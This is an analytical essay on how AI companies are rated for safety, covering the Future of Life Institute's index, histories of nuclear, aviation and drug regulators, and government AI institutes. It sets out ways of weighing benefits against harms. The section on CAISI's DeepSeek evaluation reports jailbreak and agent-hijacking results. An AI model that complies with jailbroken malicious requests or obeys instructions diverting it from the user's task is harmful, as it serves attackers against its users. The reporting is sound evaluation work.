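The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subject it grades. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In February 2026 the institute launched a campaign, which could spend up to $8 million, for AI regulation in five American states (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). The newspaper Dawn reported that the institute's president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, has also praised a coalition whose proposals include making technology executives criminally liable if their products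 cause serious harm.

Some of this advocacy appears in the index. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has ten indicators in its Information Sharing and Public Messaging domain. Four of them cover whether the company has endorsed the superintelligence statement, whether its leaders publicly acknowledge that AI could cause a catastrophe, what position it takes on AI safety laws, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. The grading scale reserves an A for a company that "publicly and legislatively advocates for stronger safety and accountability standards".

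The domain therefore rewards both openness and agreement with the institute. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, calls many warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics". If Mensch believes this, he is being candid, but the statement counts against Mistral. A company could publish everything it knew and still miss an A because it opposed a safety bill it thought was badly written.

These indicators can be defended, because a company whose leader dismisses catastrophic risks will probably prepare less for them, and a company that lobbies against safety laws may make the whole industry less careful. But this makes them evidence about preparedness and politics, which someone who saw only the category's short name in the table of grades, "Information Sharing", would not expect it to cover.

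The three indicators that reward agreement could have only a small effect on the overall scores. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators evenly, going from an F to an A on one of them would raise a company's overall score by 4.0 ÷ 10 ÷ 6, or about 0.07. All three together could be worth 0.2. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38, so they couldn't account for all of its lead even if Anthropic got full marks on all three and OpenAI got none. But 0.07 is enough to change the letter grade of a company near a boundary. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, so an endorsement from its leaders might have raised its grade to a C+.

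The reviewers don't seem to have simply rewarded companies that agree with them. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, is the only company leader the institute lists as having signed the statement, yet Z.ai got a D in that domain. Anthropic got a B+ even though its leaders didn't sign. Elon Musk has warned for years that AI could kill everyone, but xAI also got a D.

Ignoring how many people use a product is a more serious problem, because it can distort a measurement of risk. In 2026 the institute added an indicator on major safety incidents, which covers publicly reported cases and how the company responded. Its definition doesn't mention the number of users. Suppose one chatbot has 500 million users and ten serious incidents, while another has five million users and one incident. The first has more incidents, but the second has ten times as many per user. If reviewers don't adjust for this,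 they will be too harsh on popular products. They could divide incidents by users wherever companies publish the figures, which wouldn't require measuring any benefits.

Some other indicators favor certain companies. One is whether a company reported to a G7 scheme, and the institute notes that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud aren't based in a G7 country. It tried to reduce this kind of unfairness by giving reviewers a guide to Chinese AI regulation.

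In a statement to Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that the index penalises open-source work like its own. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so its customers can add their own safety controls. One of the index's indicators is whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, which is very hard to prevent once anyone can download the model. Lambert and other critics made a similar complaint about the first transparency index.

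Mistral is right that the indicator works against it, but that doesn't make the indicator biased. Anyone who downloads an open model can try to strip out its safeguards, and a safety rating should count that danger. Mistral's better argument is that open models are a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe. That is a safety benefit, so even a risk-only rater could count it. The institute lists concentration of power among the harms its benchmarks miss. Openness is only part of the reason Mistral came last. The company hasn't published a safety framework, and the reviewers also marked it down for poor results on safety benchmarks.

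### The choice of reviewers

The institute says it chose its seven reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". That may be accurate if "conflicts" means only ties to the companies, but at least two reviewers have ties to the institute's grants.

The Future of Life Institute recommended a $250,000 grant to Encode, which Sneha Revanur runs, according to the institute's *Encode* (2025). Russell signed the superintelligence statement, as Hardin (2026) noted in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. He also chaired the committee that led to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, according to CDAC Network, an affiliate of the association. The institute's *2024 Grants* and *2025 Grants* both list general support for the association.

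David Krueger, another reviewer, founded Evitable, a non-profit that wants to end the race to superintelligence. According to its Manifund fundraising page, the group was "anticipating" money from the institute, among others, but this doesn't show that any arrived.

These reviewers would probably hold the same views without the institute's money, and none of this means that any of them graded as it wished. But the index includes a short biography of each reviewer, and Revanur's mentions Encode without mentioning the grant. In its survey, the institute asks companies to describe their financial and governance ties to each of their outside evaluators. It could publish the same information about its own panel in a few lines.

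The reviewers' shared outlook probably matters more than the grants. Axios pointed out that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates with significant concerns about advanced AI, and named Russell, Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. This is partly unavoidable, because people who think AI could be catastrophic are more likely to spend years studying how, and a panel without any of them would lack expertise. The institute could still add people who know how to assess safety in other industries and have no strong public view on whether AI will destroy humanity.

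If every reviewer marked every company half a point too low, the letter grades would be too low, but the companies would stay in the same order unless several reached the bottom of the scale. The order would otherwise change only if the reviewers' pessimism affected some companies more than others, for example if they were harsher on companies whose leaders dismiss their fears. A shared outlook is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the grades than to doubt the ranking.

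### Standards that no company meets

The reviewers grade companies against an absolute standard. To get an A for Existential Safety, a company needs a "comprehensive, evidence-based strategy with quantitative safeguards" and research plans for keeping AI under control. For a B, it needs technical plans that are likely to prevent catastrophic risks. Nobody yet knows how to control AI that is much more capable than people, so even a B may be out of reach for now.

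That doesn't make the standard biased. If a company is trying to build something it doesn't know how to control, an F is a fair description of its position. Grading on a curve would hide this by giving good grades to the least unprepared companies.

The drawback is that companies at the bottom get the same grade even when their work differs. Six of the nine got an F for Existential Safety, although the institute had counted nine relevant research publications from Meta, four from Alibaba Cloud, and none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. A company that begins doing serious safety research may get the same grade for years, so the index does less to encourage improvement. SaferAI, which also uses a demanding standard, avoids some of this by showing how each company compares with the best current practice. The institute could publish a similar relative grade beside the absolute one.

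Strict standards also suit a campaigning organisation. If every company got a B+, the index would attract less press coverage and do little to support the case for regulation. The institute's press release for the December 2025 edition paired the grades with Tegmark's complaint that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants". Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, wrote that major AI labs fell short on most measures of responsibility, under a headline about "some of the worst grades possible".

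But the institute also has a reason not to grade too harshly, because it wants companies to answer its survey. Tegmark told Axios that the index was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and that their growing participation "shows that they care". Companies might stop taking part if they decided that nothing could raise their grades. The institute therefore has incentives to grade both more harshly and more leniently, but having them doesn't show that anyone changed a grade.

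### The case for trusting the grades

The institute averages the grades of separate reviewers, which limits the influence of any one extreme reviewer. Averaging doesn't remove an error that most of the reviewers share.

The published evidence is a better safeguard. The grading sheets run to more than 80 pages and cover each company under every indicator. A critic who thinks the panel is biased can give the same sheets to other experts and see whether their grades differ.

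The institute also admits that the index probably understates harm, because effects such as environmental costs are hard to measure. The index leaves out many harms as well as all the benefits. Nobody knows which omission is larger, so critics can't assume that a complete account would make the companies look better.

Companies already advertise the benefits of AI. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told a summit in Paris that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Most people who see a safety grade have already heard a lot about what AI could do for them, so a rater that looks only at danger may make their overall picture more balanced. This is the strongest defence of a risk-only index, but it is more convincing for the general public than for officials making decisions. A company's claims about how much its product helps people need checking as much as its claims about safety.

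The Future of Life Institute would argue that safety and benefits don't really compete. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) compares safety measures to brakes, which give drivers the confidence to go faster. The comparison often holds, but less well when a safeguard delays a useful model.

### Dropping Existential Safety from the scores

Existential Safety is the domain closest to the institute's campaigns. The institute says it highlights this subject even though the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it. If this domain were responsible for the poor grades, removing it should raise them considerably.

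The table uses the published letters, converted to grade points. The last column also removes Information Sharing, which contains the superintelligence and survey indicators.

| Company | All six domains | Without Existential Safety | Without Existential Safety or Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.80 | 2.68 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.26 | 2.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.14 | 2.00 |
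| Meta | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The order is the same in all three columns. (Alibaba Cloud is ahead of Z.ai here, but not in the reported scores, which are more exact.)

The reported scores allow a rough estimate of the overall grades without Existential Safety. Anthropic's average of 2.66 means its six domain scores add up to about 15.96. Its D+ in Existential Safety represents a score from 1.3 to just under 1.7, so its average across the other five domains would be between 2.85 and 2.93, which is a B-. OpenAI would rise from a C to a C+, and Google DeepMind would stay at C. The domain lowers the leaders' grades, but even without it the best company would be well below an A.

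The unchanged order is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test could hardly have come out differently. Six companies got an F in this domain, which counts as zero. Taking a zero out of an average raises each of their scores by the same proportion, so their order can't change. The three leaders' grades in this domain are too close together to have affected their order much either.

Dropping one domain also leaves the same reviewers in charge of the others, so the test won't reveal whether they are too harsh in general. It doesn't account for benefits either, because none of the domains measures them.

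The differences between domains are a little more informative, because reviewers who graded purely on their general opinion of each company would have ranked the companies in the same order in every domain. For Current Harms, which draws heavily on benchmarks from other organisations, the reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a C- and Meta a D-. For Risk Assessment, they gave Meta a D+ and the two Chinese companies an F.

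A direct test of bias would need a second panel. Someone other than the institute could choose seven qualified people with a wider range of views on AI risk and give them the same evidence and grading scales. If the new panel's grades were all higher by about the same amount, the letter grades would depend on who was grading, but the ranking could be trusted. If the order of the companies changed, the ranking would be in doubt too.

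### How people read the grades

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) quotes Tegmark saying that the index should give the public a clear picture of where AI labs stand on safety. The page also lists press coverage, including a TIME article headlined "Which AI Companies Are the Safest—and Least Safe?"

The grades don't fully support that headline. The index measures practices, and a company with careful practices may still have the more dangerous model because it is more capable. Anthropic ranks first, yet the 2026 report opens with Anthropic's Mythos system, which found thousands of unknown weaknesses in widely used software. A less careful company with a much weaker model might pose less danger today.

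The institute sometimes describes its index in terms broader than risk, calling it an assessment of "how responsibly" companies develop and deploy AI. A responsible decision about releasing a model would also consider the people it could help, and the index has no indicator for that.

Tegmark also told Kulp that he wanted "an FDA for AI", under which companies would have to convince experts that a model was safe before selling it. But the FDA, which regulates medicines in the United States, weighs a drug's benefits as well as its risks. It approves cancer drugs with severe side effects because patients would be worse off without them. An AI regulator that copied the index's indicators would be stricter than the FDA because it wouldn't take a model's benefits into account.

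Companies can misuse the grades too. Anthropic could truthfully advertise that it came first, and many customers wouldn't find out that its grade was a C+. One reviewer warned about "safety-washing", in which companies promote a product as safer than its rivals even though they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

The institute could prevent much of this by stating, in a short note beside the table, that the grades cover safety practices and don't estimate the chance of a disaster or measure how much good a company's products do. A narrower name, such as "safety practices grade", would also help, because many people will see only the letter in a news story.

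## What happened when regulators were told to promote a technology, or only to police it?

The FDA weighs a drug's benefits, but it isn't responsible for the drug industry's success. Congress once made two other American regulators responsible for the growth of the industries they policed, and removed that duty after critics said it had made them too lenient. It gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) safety duties but no promotional ones, and critics later accused the NRC of being so strict that hardly anyone built reactors. These histories help to test whether an AI assessor should have one goal or two, but the effects of the regulators' duties are hard to isolate because a lot else changed at the same time.

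### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission history, the new law left the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) with three major roles: continuing the weapons programme, promoting private nuclear power, and protecting the public from radiation. The agency that could require costly safeguards was therefore also responsible for encouraging companies to build reactors.

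According to the NRC's *Our History*, the AEC tried to ensure safety without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold back the industry. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics said the AEC's rules were too weak on reactor safety, radiation limits, the choice of sites and environmental protection.

The AEC tried to keep promotion and regulation apart. It gave regulation its own director in 1961 and moved the regulators to a different site in 1963, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both. In 1973 the AEC itself asked for a legal separation. By then supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the two jobs belonged in different agencies. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974, which split the AEC into the NRC and an energy research agency (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

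It is hard to say how much of the weakness came from the duty to promote. Reactors were quickly becoming larger and more numerous, and any regulator would have struggled to keep up. The 1973 oil crisis also gave Congress a reason to want an energy research agency, so Congress might have broken up the AEC even if nobody had complained about safety.

Splitting the agency didn't prevent the worst accident at an American nuclear power station. In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, though without a major release of dangerous radiation. The AEC had approved the plant's construction and the NRC had licensed it to operate, so the accident doesn't clearly count against either arrangement. The NRC had overlooked important dangers even though it had no duty to promote nuclear power. After the accident, it paid much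 more attention to operator training and to small equipment failures that could grow into large ones.

### The Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept its two jobs for much longer. A 1958 law told it both to regulate aviation for safety and to encourage the industry's development. In May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Lunken explains in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* that critics said the FAA had let cost-cutting affect safety, and that the transportation secretary, Federico Peña, asked Congress to reconsider the dual mandate. That October, the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996* removed language about promoting aviation and added provisions emphasising safety.

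Vote Smart's *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996* summarises the change as making the FAA responsible "only for promoting aviation safety". This overstates the change, because federal law still requires the FAA to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the transportation department, thought the change was for show. She cited a note accompanying the bill, which by her account explained that lawmakers were changing the wording but didn't intend the agency to work differently.

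The later record gives some support to Schiavo's view. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators found that the FAA had left much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own employees. Its reasons included limited staff and Boeing's greater knowledge of its own designs, and removing the FAA's duty to promote aviation addressed neither. Still, the FAA's record also includes very few fatal accidents at American airlines between 1996 and the 737 MAX crashes, and the airlines were already getting safer before 1996.

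### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Supporters of nuclear power had the opposite complaint about the NRC. Not building a reactor avoids the risk of a meltdown, but a coal plant that runs in its place pollutes the air every day. The NRC's old mission, to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of the public, gave staff little reason to consider that pollution.

President Trump's Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, supported the complaint with figures. The order stated that companies had completed 133 of the civilian reactors the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but that only two of those authorised after 1978 had entered commercial operation.

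The NRC can't have caused all of this contrast. Utilities were already cancelling orders in the 1970s, because construction costs were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected. The two reactors in the order's count are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC licensed them in 2012, and they came into service about seven years late at more than twice the planned cost, mostly because of construction problems. The NRC licensed two similar reactors in South Carolina the same year, and their owners abandoned them half-built in 2017. Slow licensing may well have discouraged other companies from applying, but there is no way to know how many.

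Congress acted on the complaint with the ADVANCE Act, which the Senate passed overwhelmingly and President Biden signed in July 2024, according to Utility Dive. Its central requirement, quoted in an NRC paper, was for the agency's mission statement to specify that it would regulate efficiently, in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The Breakthrough Institute's *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society* describes advancing those benefits as the purpose of the act.

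Much depends on how the NRC interprets "unnecessarily". A rule might be unnecessary because it adds no safety, and few people would defend such a rule. Officials might also call a rule unnecessary because they think it adds too little safety to justify the burden. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists feared the second reading, and argued that the new mission would lead the NRC to enforce only the bare minimum of safety. Supporters can reply that the NRC still has to find that a reactor provides adequate protection before licensing it, because the act changed the mission statement but not that legal standard.

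In January 2025 the NRC (2025) adopted a mission statement that says it protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. Its chairman, David Wright, said the agency should "be a part of the solution". The previous statement, which World Nuclear News reprints in *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*, did not mention enabling.

Trump's order went further four months later. It set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and required the NRC to rewrite its rules. In a report to Congress, the NRC wrote that the order urged it to consider the broader benefits of nuclear innovation and to reform its internal culture. In June 2025 Trump also dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause.

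Most of the new rules appeared in the summer of 2026. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal that might be the largest change to reactor licensing in a generation. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* counts eight proposals with comment periods in July and August, and describes the agency as nearly finished proposing its rewrite. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that the order directs the NRC to refocus on "encouraging new nuclear power development", which is close to the job Congress took away from nuclear regulators in 1974.

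The NRC's current chair, Ho Nieh, denies that the agency has lost its autonomy. *Independence does not mean isolation* (Acharya, 2026) reports his argument that regulators must license reactors faster because demand for power is rising. A regulator can work faster without lowering its standards, for instance by hiring more reviewers or dropping duplicate paperwork. But when a president has recently removed a commissioner, outsiders can't easily tell whether the remaining commissioners agree with the new policy or are afraid to oppose it.

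Accident records won't settle the argument soon because serious accidents are too rare, which is also why ten years without one are weak evidence about an AI evaluator. If a reactor has a serious accident on average once in every 10,000 years of operation, America's 95 or so reactors would together have one roughly every 105 years. Weaker rules that doubled the danger would shorten that to about 53 years.

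### How the FDA weighs a drug

FDA reviewers assess new drugs using a structured benefit-risk framework, a table with four rows. In each row they record the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons. The example below is for an invented pancreatic cancer drug.

| Row | What reviewers ask | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | How serious is the disease? | Most patients die of it, often within a year |
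| Current treatments | How well do patients do without the new drug? | Chemotherapy usually adds a few months |
| Benefit | What did the trials show, and how reliably? | Patients lived four months longer on average, but the trial was small |
| Risk and risk management | What harm does the drug do, and can doctors limit it? | 3% of patients had serious liver damage; blood tests caught most cases early |

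Reviewers then write a judgement that takes all four rows into account, without adding up points. Two careful people could fill in the same table and still disagree about approval, but their disagreement would be easier to follow because each would have to explain how they weighed the liver damage and the small trial. The first two rows also mean that reviewers can't judge the risk in isolation. The same rate of liver damage would probably be unacceptable in a drug for hay fever.

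The FDA is under pressure to be cautious even though its remit includes benefits. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) gives the usual argument that if the FDA approves a harmful drug, newspapers can find the victims and write about them. If it delays a good one, the people who die for lack of it are in an "invisible graveyard", since nobody knows which of them the drug would have saved. A paper from the Mercatus Center argues that fear of blame has led the FDA to stress protecting health over promoting it. Both organisations favour free markets and light regulation, but the incentive they describe is real. An AI rater has a similar incentive, because giving an A to a company that then causes a disaster would embarrass the rater far more than giving an undeserved C.

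The incentive alone doesn't show that the FDA is too strict. Regulators usually accept a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass its trial by luck. Lowering this threshold keeps out more useless drugs but also rejects more good ones, unless the trial is made larger. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) tried to calculate which threshold would do the least harm overall, using estimates of the death and disability each disease causes in the United States.

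A simplified example shows how the calculation works. Imagine 100 drugs that work and 100 that do nothing, with trials large enough to recognise 90% of the effective drugs at the 2.5% threshold. On average, 2.5 useless drugs would pass and 10 effective ones would fail. With trials of the same size and a 25% threshold, 25 useless drugs would pass, but only about 0.5 effective ones would fail. The looser threshold lets through 22.5 more useless drugs and rescues 9.5 effective ones:

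22.5 ÷ 9.5 ≈ 2.4

It is therefore better if losing an effective drug does more than 2.4 times as much harm as approving a useless one. That is easy to believe for a disease that kills most patients and has no good treatment, but much less likely for a milder disease that doctors can already treat.

For pancreatic cancer, Isakov and colleagues put the best threshold between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they put it between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual threshold was too lenient. They repeated the calculation for 25 of the most lethal diseases.

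FEE cites a 2015 version of this research under a subtitle that calls the FDA "far too conservative". The published results support that view for some diseases and the opposite view for others. The exact percentages depend on debatable estimates of harm. The FDA can also approve drugs for serious diseases on earlier evidence than usual, so in practice it may be less strict about pancreatic cancer than a flat 2.5% suggests. But the main result, that one fixed standard can be too strict for some products and too lax for others, doesn't depend on the exact figures.

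### Promoting an industry and weighing a product

The AEC and the FDA both had to consider benefits, but the AEC was also responsible for promoting nuclear power. Delaying a reactor therefore set back part of the AEC's own job, while FDA reviewers who reject a drug because its harms are too great have fully done theirs. An AI assessor could weigh benefits as the FDA does, without being responsible for how many people use AI or how well a country's AI companies perform.

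The case against giving an assessor a duty to promote the technology is fairly good, mainly because both sides of the nuclear debate came to agree on it after two decades of experience. The case that a safety-only body becomes too strict is weaker. Its main example is the NRC, and the economics of reactors would explain much of the decline in construction even if the NRC's licensing had been perfect. The FDA weighs benefits, yet Isakov and colleagues estimate that it is too strict about treatments for some diseases. So an AI rater told to weigh benefits might still be too cautious if the public blamed it only for being too lenient.

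The FAA's history suggests that changing the wording of a regulator's mandate may not change much else. Who inspects, how many inspectors there are and who can dismiss the people in charge may matter more than whether a law contains the word "promote".

### New remits for the AI institutes

The British and American governments both changed their AI safety institutes in 2025. In February Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said its work wouldn't change. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was concerned that the new remit left out bias.

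This mostly narrowed the list of harms. It didn't give the institute the job of promoting British AI, although its parent department has that job. On the day of the renaming, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The department therefore had an interest in the success of a company whose models its institute tests.

The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping AI systems secure. CAISI would test for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. It would also compare American systems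 with adversaries' systems, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

CAISI has a dual mandate much like the AEC's. If it found a serious flaw in a leading American model, publishing the flaw would help users but could give foreign governments a reason to regulate the model's developer.

MacKenzie took a more favourable view in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, where he saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name with support from both parties. This view has some merit, because CAISI stayed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency, and continued to test models for dangerous abilities.

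Trump has since ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence", and *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to comply. CAISI changed its name again, to CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists nearly the same duties as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### The DeepSeek evaluation

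CAISI's assessment of the Chinese developer DeepSeek was an early test of the new remit. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and in September 2025 it compared three of DeepSeek's with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

- The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
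- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.
- When CAISI used a common jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
- Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.
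- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford accused NIST of tricking readers of its report by blurring two ways of using DeepSeek's models and implying that the company was spying. People who use DeepSeek's own app send their prompts to servers in China, which Hartford accepts is a real concern. But DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, and people who run those on their own computers send nothing to China.

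CAISI's method answers part of Hartford's objection. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) covers the tests, which CAISI ran on downloaded weights instead of DeepSeek's online service. The jailbreaking and hijacking results therefore apply to anyone who runs the models without extra protection, wherever the computer is. The objection is stronger against Lutnick's warning, which covered foreign AI in general, than against CAISI's measurements.

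CAISI's choice of questions is harder to defend. It counted how often models repeated Chinese propaganda, but its main findings include no similar count for claims the American government favours, so a model biased toward Washington could do well. The cost finding also rests on one American model and is weak evidence about the others. Neither problem could explain a gap as large as 94% to 8%, so the security warning seems sound even though the government that issued it wanted DeepSeek to lose.

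CAISI has since published results that were less welcome to that government. In May 2026, NIST reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models but cheaper than a comparable one on five of seven benchmarks. One of the tests was private, which stops developers from training for it but also stops outsiders from checking it. In July, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that another Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall abilities matched those of an American model released six months earlier, and its cyber abilities matched those of one released only four months earlier. It also seemed to resist jailbreaking and hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models, though it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. These findings suggest that the staff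 were not simply trying to make China look bad.

### Secrecy and the White House in 2026

Governments can mislead the public by choosing which results to publish, as can companies that block unfavourable reports. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, wrote in June that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models' abilities. That month's executive order on voluntary cyber reviews had also told other agencies, including the National Security Agency, to create a classified process for measuring such abilities.

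There are good reasons to classify some of this work. A detailed account of how a model breaks into power stations, for example, could help someone repeat the attack. But Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers, and he praised CAISI for publicly exposing weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. Although he was defending openness, he also valued the institute partly as a competitor to China.

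By November the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The claim about publishing is slightly too broad, because NIST's list of publications includes the July assessment of GLM-5.2, new draft guidance on evaluating models, and an item on Z.ai's next model, which came out in August. If the government publishes its findings on Chinese models but classifies those on American ones, readers will see only the Chinese models' weaknesses.

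The institute's position in the government has also become less clear. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that White House officials had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office, although the institute is part of the Commerce Department. The White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unreleased in September. Informal reporting makes interference harder to detect, because an order to drop a test could come in a phone call that leaves no record, but it doesn't prove that anyone has changed a finding.

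## How could a rating count benefits as well as harms?

An assessor that considers benefits, as the FDA does, needs a way to compare them with harms. A remit that mentions both innovation and security, like CAISI's, doesn't settle what to do about a model that is both very useful and rather dangerous. At least four methods exist, and they can rank the same two products differently.

### Four methods and two systems

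Suppose a rater scores two AI systems in points. System A scores 80 for benefit and 40 for harm, while System B scores 50 for benefit and 20 for harm. A rater who looked only at harm would rank B first.

The simplest method is to publish both scores side by side. The rater then doesn't have to decide how much benefit makes up for a given harm, but it has to assume that readers can decide this and will see both numbers. Some readers may see only one, because A's developer will probably advertise the 80 and B's developer the 20.

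A rater could instead subtract harm from benefit and publish one net score. A then gets 80 − 40 = 40 and B gets 50 − 20 = 30, so A wins. This is convenient for anyone who wants a single answer, but it assumes that a point of harm matters exactly as much as a point of benefit. Someone who thinks harm matters *w* times as much would calculate 80 − 40*w* for A and 50 − 20*w* for B. A stays ahead only if:

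80 − 40*w* > 50 − 20*w*, which is the same as *w* < 1.5

If harm counts double, A scores 0 and B scores 10. The winner therefore depends on a value judgement that readers of the net score can't see. Ratings that cover only risk also involve value judgements. The AI Safety Index, for example, weights its six domains equally. A rater who wants a net score could at least publish the weight at which the order changes, so that readers who give harm more weight than that know to prefer B.

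Under the third method, the rater fails systems whose harm exceeds a set limit, whatever their benefits, and ranks the rest by benefit. If the limit is 50, both systems pass and A wins. If the limit is 30, only B passes, and A would fail even if its benefit were 8,000. The rater has to justify the limit and measure harm accurately enough to apply it. The method also gives developers little reason to reduce harm further once they have passed. With a limit of 50, A's developer wouldn't gain anything in the ranking by cutting A's harm from 40 to 10.

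The fourth method is to plot each system's benefit against its harm, which shows when one system beats another on both counts. Neither A nor B beats the other on both. Suppose a system C has a benefit of 45 and a harm of 30. B is more useful and less harmful than C, so B is the better choice no matter how much weight harm gets. The systems that no other system beats on both counts make up the Pareto frontier.

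*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) compares AI biology assistants by dominance, where one option dominates another if it is no worse on any measure and better on at least one. It uses four measures, including accuracy on ordinary biology questions and how often safeguards interfere with legitimate requests, and doesn't combine them because they measure different things. This method requires few assumptions, but it often leaves several systems, none of which dominates another. Adding measures makes this worse, because nearly every system will be best at something.

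### A small chance of an enormous loss

Now suppose that A also has a small probability *p* of causing a loss of 1,000,000 points, while B has no such risk. A's average net score falls to 40 − 1,000,000*p*, and A beats B only if:

40 − 1,000,000*p* > 30, which is the same as *p* < 1 in 100,000

The table shows how each method ranks the two systems at different values of *p*. A's harm includes the average loss from a catastrophe.

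| Method | No chance of catastrophe | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm alone | B wins, 20 to 40 | B wins, 20 to 41 | B wins, 20 to 140 |
| Separate scores | A has 80 and 40; B has 50 and 20 | A has 80 and 41 | A has 80 and 140 |
| Benefit minus harm | A wins, 40 to 30 | A wins, 39 to 30 | B wins, 30 to −60 |
| Harm limit of 50, then benefit | A wins | A wins | B wins, because A fails |
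| Plot | Neither beats the other | Neither beats the other | Neither beats the other |

No current test can show whether A's risk is above or below 1 in 100,000. Even if the danger were a simple fault that appeared at random, evaluators would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 100,000 (0.99999^300,000 ≈ 0.05). The trials would also have to resemble real use, including by attackers with methods nobody has thought of yet. A catastrophe would also depend on who obtained the model and how well everyone else had prepared, and evaluators can't reproduce those conditions in hundreds of thousands of trials.

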